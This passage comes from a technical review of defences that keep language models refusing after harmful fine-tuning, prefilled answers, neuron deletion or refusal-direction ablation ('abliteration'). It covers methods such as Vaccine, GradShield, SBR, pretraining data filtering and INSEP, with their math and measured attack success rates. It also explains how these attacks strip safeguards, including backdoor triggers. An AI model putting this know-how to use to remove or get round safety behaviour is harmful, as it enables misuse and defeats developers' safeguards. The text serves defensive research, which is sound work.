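Akram and colleagues combined the two methods into VaccineBooster, which computes g_s with shifted activations and then adds Booster's term. They prepared Llama 2 7B in three ways, and all three versions refused every test request. They then fine-tuned each version on 500 harmful examples.

| Defence | Requests refused after the attack | Moderation score (lower is safer) |
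|---|---|---|
| Vaccine only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 50% | 0.401 |
| VaccineBooster | 20% | 0.315 |

Akram and colleagues see a trade-off in which shifting the activations makes the answers less harmful and weakening the gradients preserves explicit refusals. The evidence is weak. They used ten requests, so the gap between 20% and 50% is three answers, and a repeat of the hybrid run gave 40% instead of 20%. They acknowledge these limits. The experiment also had no undefended model for comparison, so it can't show how much any of the three defences helped.

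LoX (2025) needs no further training. Zloczower and colleagues describe it as strengthening the main directions of the weight change that safety training produced. For example, if safety training moved a model 2 units along one direction, and refusal fails when less than 1 unit is left, an attack has to undo 1 unit. Moving the model another 2 units in the same direction raises that to 3. This helps against attacks that reverse the original change, but it may make no difference if fine-tuning removes refusal by changing the weights in some other direction, as it did when researchers froze the weights that carried safety.

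### Filtering the training examples

GradShield removes harmful examples from the customer's data instead of restricting the weight updates. It first trains the model on all the data and tests its safety. If the model fails, GradShield scores each example, removes those with the highest scores and trains again from the start.

Each training example's score is computed using a single direction in weight space. Let S be the model's score for the token "I" minus its score for "Sure" at the start of its answer to a harmful request, so a high S means the model is likely to refuse. The direction is s, the gradient of S with respect to the weights. If g is the gradient of the loss on a training example, that example's score is the dot product g·s. For example, if g = (3, 1) and s = (2, 0), the score is 6. A training step of −0.1g would then change S by about −0.6, making refusal less likely.

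Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. GradShield lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 1%, and the model learned to summarise as well as it did without a defence. When they replaced the harmful examples with 100 of the obedience examples that Qi and colleagues introduced, the rate was 75% without a defence, 29% after filtering the text with OpenAI's moderation model, and 1% with GradShield.

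GradShield also lowered the attack success rate on datasets that were mostly harmful, but it needed more rounds of filtering. When 70% of the examples were harmful, the attack success rate was 45% after one round and 0% after two. When 90% were harmful, the rate was 95% after one round and 25% after two.

GradShield picked out most of the harmful examples using a direction, s, found from one harmful request, even though many different weight changes can undo refusal. One direction can be enough because GradShield deletes the whole example. Projecting the example's gradient onto the space orthogonal to s would remove only the part along s, and training would still follow the rest.

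GradShield measures every gradient at the starting weights, so it could miss examples that cause damage later in training, through curvature. Hu and colleagues also assume that the provider's safety test is reliable and exclude attacks that would pass it, such as examples written in a cipher or harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

### The argument against blocking directions

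The general case against a defence that blocks a subspace, which Lu and colleagues make in part, rests on four premises:

1. The defence blocks weight changes in a subspace S and allows all others.
2. Part of the gradient of the harmful loss lies outside S.
3. Following that part leads to a model that gives harmful answers and is still competent.
4. The attacker can train for enough steps to get there.

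The attack succeeds if all four premises are true. The second is almost always true of real gradients, so it does little to distinguish strong defences from weak ones. A defence's strength depends on how much of the gradient lies outside.

Let G be the gradient of the harmful loss and P the projection onto S. The share of the gradient's energy outside S is

q = ‖(I − P)G‖² / ‖G‖²

Ponkshe and colleagues use this quantity, q, which is 1 minus their energy ratio. With a small step size η, the update under the defence is −η(I − P)G, and the harmful loss falls by about ηq‖G‖² instead of η‖G‖². As long as the gradient and q stay roughly the same, the attack needs 1/q times as many steps. If the optimiser keeps the length of each step fixed, as AdamW roughly does, the factor is only 1/√q.

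The number of blocked dimensions doesn't appear in the formula. The table applies it to a matrix with 4,096 output directions.

| Blocked output directions | Share of energy left, q | Steps needed, ordinary gradient descent | Steps needed, fixed step length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random ones | 99.5% | 1.005 times as many | 1.002 times as many |
| 1,000 random ones | 75.6% | 1.3 times as many | 1.15 times as many |
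| 20 that hold 95% of the energy | 5% | 20 times as many | 4.5 times as many |
| 1 that holds 99% of the energy | 1% | 100 times as many | 10 times as many |

Blocking 20 well-chosen directions can therefore do as much as blocking about 3,900 random ones. The concentration in the third row is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found refusal gradients about as concentrated, although they did not report the figure for harmful gradients. A defence need not be weak just because S covers only a tiny part of weight space.

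A useful defence needs a small q for harmful examples and a large q for the customer's task. The top directions of the difference between chat and base models do not meet this requirement, because q is the same for harmful and mathematical updates. Blocking half of the directions would slow both kinds of learning equally.

The null-space projection comes much closer. The gradient from a harmful example is a sum of terms δxᵀ, where x is an input to the matrix. P removes each term whose x lies in the subspace that the sampled prompts use. Inputs from mathematics problems lie partly outside that subspace, so the model can still learn from them. This would explain how the method could block a large part of the harmful gradient without lowering accuracy.

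A small q doesn't guarantee safety, because the gradient changes as the weights move. The part of the gradient outside S can grow through curvature, or it can shrink to nothing before the model becomes harmful. The third premise is about what happens over the whole of training, and only experiments can settle it. The freezing tests support it, since fine-tuning still removed refusal when some weights were frozen, but each new choice of S needs its own test. Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who controls the training.

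Lisa, Vaccine and Booster don't block a subspace, so the argument applies to them only loosely. They make some paths slower or longer, and whether an attacker can still complete one depends on the number of steps.

### What happens when training continues

Lu and colleagues compared these three defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using four tasks in which 10% of the training examples were harmful. They trained the model for 20 passes through the data, long enough for it to learn the tasks well. The table gives averages over the four tasks.

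| Defence | Harmful answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.70% | 78.07% |
| Vaccine | 62.53% | 73.34% |
| Booster | 62.33% | 73.66% |
| Lisa | 52.45% | 73.50% |

All three defences lowered task performance by more than four points, and none prevented most of the harm. Lisa did better on Qwen 2.5 7B. When 5% of the data were harmful, it held the harmful score to 26.3%, compared with 66.5% with no defence, but the score rose to 45.0% when 30% were harmful. Lisa's harmful scores on Gemma 1.1 7B were about as high as on Llama. Lu and colleagues used the settings that the three defences' developers recommend, which may not suit such long training. They also compared the defences with one of their own, which anchors the final hidden state.

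Zloczower and colleagues studied the effect of longer training directly. They surveyed 15 defences, 12 of them published since 2025, and found that each assumes that the attacker is limited in some way. Vaccine is designed for shifts up to a fixed size, for example, and Booster for one simulated step. Once the developer releases the weights, an attacker can exceed those limits.

Zloczower and colleagues then tested six of the defences on four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The six included Vaccine and Booster, but not Lisa or LoX. Two of the six are meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability, while the other four are mainly meant to stop the model from learning harmful answers. The researchers trained each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, and each run made three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. They saved the model at 21 points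 in each run and had each saved version answer 1,000 new harmful requests. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they would be to someone with harmful aims.

The model became more harmful in all 72 runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished three passes at between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528.

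Even an increase of 0.022 in harmfulness counts as "more harmful at the end". The clearest exception was VAA, a defence that trains the model to refuse even when its weights are changed slightly, and concentrates on the safety examples the model handles worst. With VAA, Zephyr 7B's harmfulness never rose above 0.069. But the defence also made the model much less useful. Its accuracy on four general tests was only 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 37.8% at the highest learning rate.

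In some other runs, the attack made the model more harmful but less competent. With VAA on Qwen3 8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while accuracy fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, about the level of random guessing on four-option questions. That run failed for an attacker who wants a capable model, so the third premise isn't always true. But with Vaccine on Llama 2 7B, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and accuracy rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

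Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination of model, defence and learning rate only once, and used the same harmful dataset every time. Their attack was simple and not adapted to any of the defences, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

### When raising the cost is enough

A defence that an attacker can eventually defeat may still be worth having if it makes attacks harder, as locks and passwords do. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful training. Whether a delay helps depends on who pays for the extra training steps and whether anyone can stop the training.

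On a fine-tuning service, the provider can limit the number of steps, enforce its restrictions throughout training and test the model before handing it over. Many customers with harmful examples in their data don't want to remove refusal, and they will stop once the model has learned their task. If a defence multiplies the number of steps needed to remove refusal by five, most of these customers will stop before refusal fails.

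*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* reports that an undefended Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 40.8% of requests after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset in which 5% of the examples were harmful. The figure was 22.8% with Safe LoRA, 16.0% with the better of two versions of Lisa and 1.2% with the null-space projection. These defences also need checking on harmless data, because when the dataset contained no harmful examples, the figure was 14.4% with Lisa and 8.8% for the undefended model.

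Slowing an attack helps much less once the weights are public, because one person can complete it and share the resulting model with everyone else. Even an attack ten times as long would also be practical, since Akram and colleagues completed all their safety training and attacks on a 7-billion-weight model in about three hours on a single graphics processor.

Zloczower and colleagues often measured far shorter delays than that. In most of their runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

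## Defences that fix the model's output or withhold the knowledge

Instead of protecting directions in weight space, a provider can try to keep the model's output fixed while letting the weights change freely, because training can make a model harmful only by changing what it writes. A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that anyone who removes its refusals gains less.

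### Anchoring the last hidden state

The weights affect the next token only through the vector h that enters the unembedding matrix after the last layer. Each token's score is the dot product of h and that token's row of the matrix. Lu and colleagues call the input to this matrix a geometric bottleneck. Their defence, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), keeps h close to its value in the safe model.

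Before the customer's training starts, the provider picks a few harmful questions, called anchors, such as "How to make a homemade bomb?". It runs the safe model on each anchor x and stores the vector at the last token of the question, h_ref(x). During fine-tuning, it minimises

L = L_task + (λ/K) Σ ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

where L_task is the ordinary loss on the customer's data, the sum runs over the K anchors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the stored vector is (3, 1) and training has moved it to (1, 2), that anchor contributes 4 + 1 = 5 to the sum. The weights may change in any direction that leaves these vectors in place.

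Lu and colleagues tested SBR with eight anchors in the comparison where Lisa, Vaccine and Booster left more than half of the answers harmful. The average harmful score was 5.68%, compared with 70.7% without a defence. Task performance was 78.17%, about the same as without a defence, and training took about 7% more computation. When they varied the share of harmful examples from 5% to 30% on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the harmful score stayed between 4.1% and 10.3%.

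One anchor worked nearly as well as eight. On the film-review task, one randomly chosen anchor cut the harmful score from 67.8% to about 6%. To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured distances between final vectors in the original model. Other harmful questions were on average about 2.5 away from the bomb question, while harmless texts were about 6.8 away. This fits the evidence that many refusals share one signal, since preserving that signal for one question would tend to preserve it for the others.

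The harmless texts were all film reviews, however, so they differed from the harmful questions in format and subject as well as in harmfulness. Harmless questions about chemistry or locks would have been a harder comparison, and would also have tested whether the anchor makes a model refuse requests that only sound dangerous, which none of the four tasks does.

### Moving the anchor to earlier layers

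If the last layer is a bottleneck, the same penalty should fail at any other layer. Lu and colleagues applied it at different depths of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The harmful score was 76.8% with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9% at layer 30 and 5.8% at layer 32. With the penalty at layer 30, the two unconstrained layers after it were enough for training to rebuild most of the harmful behaviour. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues froze the early layers, the damage moved to later ones.

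Activations usually grow with depth, so a fixed λ would have penalised the early layers less. That could explain some of the slow decline from layer 2 to layer 30, but it is less likely to explain the 50-point fall over the last two layers.

Even with SBR, many updates must exist that leave the anchors unchanged and make the model comply with other harmful questions. Eight anchors put only 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 conditions on the update, while the LoRA matrices in this experiment have about 42 million trainable numbers. SBR works because ordinary harmful training doesn't find these updates. Training that moves one harmful question away from refusal apparently moves the anchors too, which the penalty counteracts.

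A backdoor attack is a harder test of this, because it teaches the model to refuse harmful questions unless they contain a secret trigger. With the trigger present, the harmful score was 65.7% for the undefended model and 4.7% with SBR. The anchors contained no trigger, so their protection extended to questions that the attack had deliberately set apart from them. An attacker who knew the anchors could try to teach the model to treat those questions as exceptions, but this experiment did not test that.

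### Holding the first tokens of the answer

The vector at the end of a question determines only the first token of the answer. SBR does not constrain the vectors for later tokens, so it relies on the opening of the answer to determine the rest.

There is good evidence that safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens of a model's answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that the chat version of Llama 2 7B began 96% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they made the base model, which had no safety training, begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Harmful fine-tuning changed the opening tokens most, and six training steps raised the chat model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

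Qi and colleagues therefore designed a defence, which Lu and colleagues call DeepAlign, that slows learning on the first five tokens of every training answer. For each token, let Δ be the log of its probability under the safe model minus the log of its probability under the model in training. The defence multiplies the token's gradient by

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

At the start Δ is 0 and w is 1, so training proceeds normally. Once training has made a token 20 times as likely, Δ is about −3. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so w is 0.005 and learning has almost stopped. For later tokens, β is 0.1, so w is still 0.85.

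On Llama 2 7B, this lowered the attack success rate from 88.9% to 4.6% after training on 100 harmful examples, and from 79.5% to 8.1% after training on the obedience examples from the 2023 work on fine-tuning attacks. It also lowered accuracy on school mathematics after fine-tuning, from 41.7% to 37.4%.

DeepAlign did less well in the longer runs by Lu and colleagues, with an average harmful score of 25.1%, though this was still far better than Lisa, Vaccine or Booster. Its average task performance was two points below the undefended model's. Tasks such as sentiment classification lost only about 1.5 points each, although Lu and colleagues attribute the lower average to them because the defence restricts their entire single-token answer. The loss was larger on general instructions, where the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 43.9% to 33.6%, while its mathematics accuracy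 rose by five points. The general-instruction test had only 105 questions, so the reason for the loss is unclear.

SBR probably interferes less than DeepAlign because it applies its penalty to the provider's own harmful questions, while DeepAlign applies its limit to every example the customer supplies, including harmless ones.

### What an output constraint leaves open

Both defences are terms in the training loss, so they work only where the provider runs the training and do nothing for open models.

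The tests of SBR also use requests similar to its anchors. The anchors, the attacker's examples and the test questions are mostly short, blunt requests, and Lu and colleagues drew the attack and test sets from the same collection, BeaverTails. One anchor asks how to make a homemade bomb, and one of the attacker's questions asks for the cheapest way to make one. Requests in other forms might be further from the anchors. For instance, an English anchor might give poor protection in the languages where Ifebi and colleagues found refusal weakest.

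Lu and colleagues acknowledge that SBR doesn't stop jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone, and that it can preserve only the safety the original model had. An attacker who can write the start of the model's answer also gets past the tokens that these defences protect. Qi and colleagues found that an unmodified Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

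Training can extend refusal further into the answer. Qi and colleagues trained the model on examples that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. This cut the 42.1% to 2.8%, though harmful fine-tuning could still undo the model's safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training with a similar effect. At token positions 20 to 100, it suppressed harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, averaged over three models.

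### Filtering the pre-training data

Refusal is easy to remove because the model can already produce the answer. If it has never learned the relevant facts, fine-tuning has to add them, and the attacker has to find training data that contains them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

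The filter first searches every document for terms from a list and keeps those with fewer than two, which make up more than 90% of the documents. A small language model trained as a classifier then checks the rest to determine which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two listed terms, which came to 8.42% of the main pre-training documents and 9.36% of those in a shorter final stage of training.

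O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a version of the test where the models scored each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models performed at about chance. They showed no clear loss of general ability.

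The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The models still resisted this attack, whereas earlier protections had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia text, and the models' scores on the biology questions did not rise. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model so that its activations on dangerous text become orthogonal to the original ones. Even unrelated training can undo circuit breaking because the method hides knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has no such knowledge to recover.

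Running ten thousand steps is feasible, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing time, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Someone who already has expert material on real weapons wouldn't face that obstacle.

### Knowledge in the prompt and behaviour that needs no knowledge

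Filtering does little once someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking stopped a filtered model from using the abstract to answer, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given a passage containing the answer. The researchers point out that a person who can search for the passage may not need the model much, although this is less reassuring if the model can combine many sources or plan the work.

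Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for general dispositions. Other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from pre-training, and their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts from a small share of documents to answer a technical question, but can write an insult or agree to a harmful request without them. Filtering could therefore reduce a model's help with biological weapons but do little to reduce harassment or threats.

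Before training the model, the developer has to decide what to remove from the data, and legitimate users lose the same knowledge as attackers. The experiment doesn't show how well filtering works at larger scale. The models were small, had no training to follow instructions, and answered factual questions instead of carrying out tasks. A much more capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

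### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied a related idea to a far larger open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has nearly three trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company aimed to keep open weights from advancing the limits of cyber capability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills.

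The company compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the test, in which a model gets source code and a short hint and must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%. The failure rate doubled, but the released model still solved most of the tasks.

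The predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on this test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The new training raised the score by 47.7 points with the removal and would have raised it by 57.2 without it, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the gain. Attackers could also have used the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%.

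The timing of the removal may explain part of the small effect. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security. The models in *Deep Ignorance* never saw the filtered text. Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work than specialist biology, because someone who can read code, find its faults and test fixes has most of the skills needed to exploit those faults. Removing more would probably have made the model worse at coding and at helping defenders find flaws in their own software.

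The comparison covers the model as released, so it doesn't measure how much fine-tuning on hacking examples would restore the missing 9.5 points. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing when the British and American AI safety institutes tested it, so refusals would not have been much of a barrier anyway.

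## Defences against removing a refusal direction

If a released model contains dangerous knowledge, its refusals are the main barrier to misuse, and directional ablation can remove them without any training. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared five newer open models with older ones. After direction-based removal, the newer models' refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point lower to 37 points higher than those of the older models, so not all newer releases resist removal. Several teams have trained or edited models to keep refusing after ablation.

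A defence against removing a refusal direction can spread refusal over more directions, move it to another direction or hide it from the attacker. Suppose a model refuses if at least 6 units of refusal signal reach its last layer, and it normally writes its entire refusal signal, 10 units, along the direction r. Removing r leaves no refusal signal, so the model complies.

- Spreading: the model writes 2 units along each of five orthogonal directions. Removing one leaves 8 units and the model still refuses, so the attacker has to remove three.
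- Moving: the model writes all 10 units along a different direction, s. Removing r now has no effect, but an attacker who measures the defended model can find s and remove that.
- Hiding: the signal still lies along one direction, but the usual measurement points somewhere else. An attacker who finds the right direction by another method needs to remove only that one.

Only spreading forces the attacker to make a larger edit.

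### Why defences against fine-tuning give little protection

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested two defences for released weights. TAR simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM makes the gradients for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions, so that training on harmful text ruins the model's general ability.

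Two simpler methods that need no training, directional ablation and supplying the start of the model's answer, raised attack success against both defences. It rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the benchmark. Kuo and colleagues also tested three other defences against fine-tuning, including Vaccine and Booster. On Llama 3.1 8B, ablation succeeded on 79% to 98% of harmful requests with these defences and on 99% without any defence.

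These rates describe a persistent attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried many versions of the edit and counted a success if any of the edited models answered the request. The results for TAR are also uncertain. One model with TAR already gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, and the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same attack on that benchmark.

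TAR and SEAM probably offer little protection because they are designed to resist gradient-based training. Ablation calculates the new weights directly, without training, so making training slow or damaging doesn't prevent it. Kuo and colleagues conclude that simple attacks will keep working as long as the harmful knowledge remains in the model, which is also the argument for filtering such knowledge out of the training data.

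### Training while the direction is missing

A more direct defence is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. ReFAT, from 2025, removes the direction from the activations with probability one half and recalculates it every four steps. Young reports that this cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. DeepRefusal, also from 2025, removes the direction at random during fine-tuning so the model learns to rebuild its refusal. According to Young, it cut attack success by about 95%.

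Kuo and colleagues apply the idea to the weights in a method they call abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, computes a refusal direction at every layer and ablates the copy at the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. It then updates the original model to reduce

−log C_harm + 2C_refuse

where C_harm is the ablated copy's loss on harmful answers and C_refuse is the unedited model's loss on refusals. The first term falls as harmful answers become less likely in the copy.

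ART lowered the success rate of ablation from 93% to 49% on a Gemma 3 model with one billion weights, and from 99% to 65% on Llama 3.1 8B. It did not protect against harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded on about 77% of requests with or without ART. The Gemma model also refused 11% of ordinary instructions after ART, up from none.

The loss does not require the ablated copy to refuse. A copy that gives evasive or meaningless answers also assigns a low probability to the harmful text, so a model can do well on the first term without learning a second way to refuse.

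These results don't show whether refusal spread across several directions or moved to a different one. If training always removed the same direction r, the model could keep refusing by writing the whole signal along another direction, s. Recalculating the direction makes this harder, because training would soon remove s too. The model could then learn a backup signal or one that the calculation fails to detect.

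Young cites a study of one 7-billion-weight model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it confined to a few directions. Such a defence may stop an attacker who reuses the old direction and layer, but not one who measures the direction again in the retrained model.

### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suggest that refusal is easy to remove because models learn to refuse in short, nearly identical phrases. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer answers, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. They also included 5,711 harmless examples to keep the models useful.

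For each trained model, they then calculated new refusal directions and chose the one whose removal reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent. The table also shows how much the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests fell.

| Model | Refusals after ablation, original training | Refusals after ablation, longer refusals | Fall in distance, original training | Fall in distance, longer refusals |
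|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 26% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 34% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 38% | 13% |

Abu Shairah and colleagues take the smaller fall in distance as evidence that the longer answers spread refusal over more dimensions. The Llama results make this explanation doubtful, because the distance fell by similar amounts, 26% and 18%, but the refusal rates differ by 72 points. The work on separate harm and refusal signals also showed that a model can keep harmful and harmless requests apart without refusing the harmful ones.

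Their other evidence is that ablation did more damage to general ability after the new training. Ablating the retrained models lowered MMLU scores by 4.6 points on Llama and 5.2 on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for the originals. The larger Qwen model lost half a point. This suggests that in the first two models the removed direction carried more than refusal. The result shows that refusal became harder to separate from general ability, but it doesn't show that refusal spread across more directions, because a single direction that carried both would produce the same loss.

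The longer answers may also have moved refusal to a later point in the text. A model that starts with a neutral overview doesn't need to signal a refusal at the end of the prompt, where attackers usually measure the direction. The judge in this experiment labelled answers as safe or unsafe, so an ablated model that gave only the overview would also count as refusing. Measuring the direction within the answer, just before the explicit refusal, would help show whether refusal had moved. Abu Shairah and colleagues removed only one direction at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how many an attacker would have to remove.

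### Refusing without the main safety neurons

*Mask2Shield* (Ying, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defends against an attack that deletes neurons, the individual units inside each MLP. It finds the neurons most strongly associated with safety and trains the model to refuse harmful requests with those neurons' activations set to zero. On harmless requests, it leaves the neurons on and trains the model to match the original model's answers.

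The team tested ten models on 313 harmful requests. After training, they identified the safety neurons again and deleted them. The defence reduced the number of harmful answers from between 80 and 279 to between 1 and 44.

Comparisons with other forms of training give good evidence that masking the safety neurons during training spread refusal over more neurons. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, deletion produced 2 harmful answers after training with the safety neurons masked, compared with 209 after the same training with a random mask of the same size and 220 with no mask. Two other models showed the same pattern. The benefit therefore came from making the model refuse without those particular neurons, not from extra refusal training.

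The defence could instead have moved refusal to neurons that the first selection method missed. To test this, Ying and colleagues retrained four models and attacked them with a different method, which selects and deletes neurons in five rounds. The retrained models gave harmful answers to at most 6% of AdvBench requests, compared with an average of 96% for undefended models. In a separate test on a small Llama model, they deleted the 5% of neurons that ranked highest for safety. The model then gave 18 harmful answers out of 313, but about a third of its outputs were no longer valid text. Neither method found a small group of neurons whose deletion was enough to remove refusal.

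Refusal can be spread over many neurons and still lie along one direction. If ten neurons each write one unit along r, deleting one neuron leaves nine units, but removing r leaves none. Mask2Shield's training might have taught many more neurons to write along the same direction. Ying and colleagues state that they did not test directional ablation, so Mask2Shield may offer no protection against it.

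### Random substitutes for the direction

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits the weights without further training. The method, AMRA, replaces the part of each layer's output that lies along the refusal direction with a random vector, called an alias. It then changes the matrices that read the residual stream so that they respond to the alias as they did to the original. With one refusal direction r of length 1 and an alias a, the change to an output matrix is

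W′ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

Suppose a layer writes (3, 1, 0) for a harmful request, with r = (1, 0, 0) and a = (0, 0, 0.5). The edit replaces 3r with 3a, so the edited layer writes (0, 1, 1.5). A later matrix that used the first number to trigger refusal can double the third number instead and still get 3.

In this example, the defence only moves the signal to the third direction. The layer writes (0, 1, 0) for a harmless request both before and after the edit, so an attacker could find the new direction by comparing the averages again. The defence may work better when it edits many matrices and gives each its own random alias, because random aliases in a wide residual stream are nearly orthogonal and no single direction can cover them all.

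Truong measured refusal with a score on which higher values mean stronger refusal, and recalculated the refusal direction after applying AMRA. AMRA raised the score after ablation from 5.69 to 7.85 on Llama 3 8B, and from −16.01 to −1.31 on Gemma 2 9B. The defended Gemma model had scored 7.20 before ablation, however, so it still lost much of its refusal. AMRA also cut Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

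Truong acknowledges that AMRA makes the refusal direction harder to find but does not strengthen refusal. The developer has to apply AMRA before the model's first release, because anyone with the original weights can edit those instead. A related defence from September 2026 adds a strong decoy signal so that the attacker removes the wrong direction. Young reports that it cut attack success on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%.

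### Making harmful and harmless requests overlap

INSEP, published in November 2026, targets the usual way of finding the direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, train a model so that harmful and harmless activations look alike along the difference-of-means direction. For each group of requests, they calculate how far the activations lie along this direction. If the two groups have means m₁ and m₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, their separability is

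d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

If the means are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, d is 4. Moving the first mean to 1.1 reduces d to 0.01. Shrinking every activation would not reduce d, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

The method starts each training step with 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and keeps the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It then updates a small LoRA adapter to make the two groups harder to tell apart. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and train the model to refuse even after someone has supplied a compliant opening to its reply. Without these terms, the model could make the two groups overlap by treating every request the same way.

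In a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights, training reduced a classifier's score for separating the groups along the difference of means from 0.997 to 0.488, about chance. Another linear classifier still scored 0.999, so the information remained in another direction.

Kuo and colleagues suggest that defences work better when harmful and harmless activations remain clearly separate, and Abu Shairah and colleagues make a similar argument. INSEP is consistent with this despite an apparent conflict. It tries to keep the difference that a model needs in order to refuse only harmful requests, and to eliminate the difference that reveals how to remove refusal, which is the only kind that helps an attacker.

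Brugere and colleagues also tried removing the direction that the successful classifier used. After this edit, the undefended model's answers scored 0.395 for harm on a scale from 0 to 1, and the defended model's scored 0.036, so refusal had not simply moved to that direction. The direction separated the requests even in the first layer of the original model, which suggests that it reflected their content rather than the decision to refuse.

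None of this shows that INSEP spreads refusal across several directions, because one direction can control refusal without appearing in the difference of means. Suppose that a later layer triggers a refusal whenever the second number in an activation is above 1 or below −1. If half of the harmful requests produce (0, 2), the other half produce (0, −2), and harmless requests produce (0, 0), then harmful and harmless requests have the same average activation. The difference of means is zero, but setting the second number to zero would still stop every refusal. The example is simpler than the trained model, in which a linear classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests.

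Two further experiments suggest that hiding the direction explains only part of INSEP's protection. On Qwen 2.5 7B, a score that combines safety with answer quality was 0.471 without a defence and 0.878 with INSEP. It was 0.692 when the team dropped the separability term and chose the training requests at random, so just over half of the improvement came from training on refusals, harmless answers and compliant openings. On the small Llama model, an attacker who could measure the direction at any of five token positions raised the harm score to 0.328 with INSEP, against 0.795 without a defence. Training INSEP at all five positions cut the score to 0.133, so some of the protection depends on the defender guessing where the attacker will measure.

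### Seven defences on eight models

Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained each defence three times on each model and tested it against five attacks, including plain directional ablation, removing several related directions, and supplying the start of the model's reply. Attackers could recalculate the refusal direction on each defended model.

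A low harm score may only mean that a defence has broken the model, because gibberish and evasive replies contain nothing harmful. The team therefore calculated a composite score:

(1 − harm) × quality × retained knowledge

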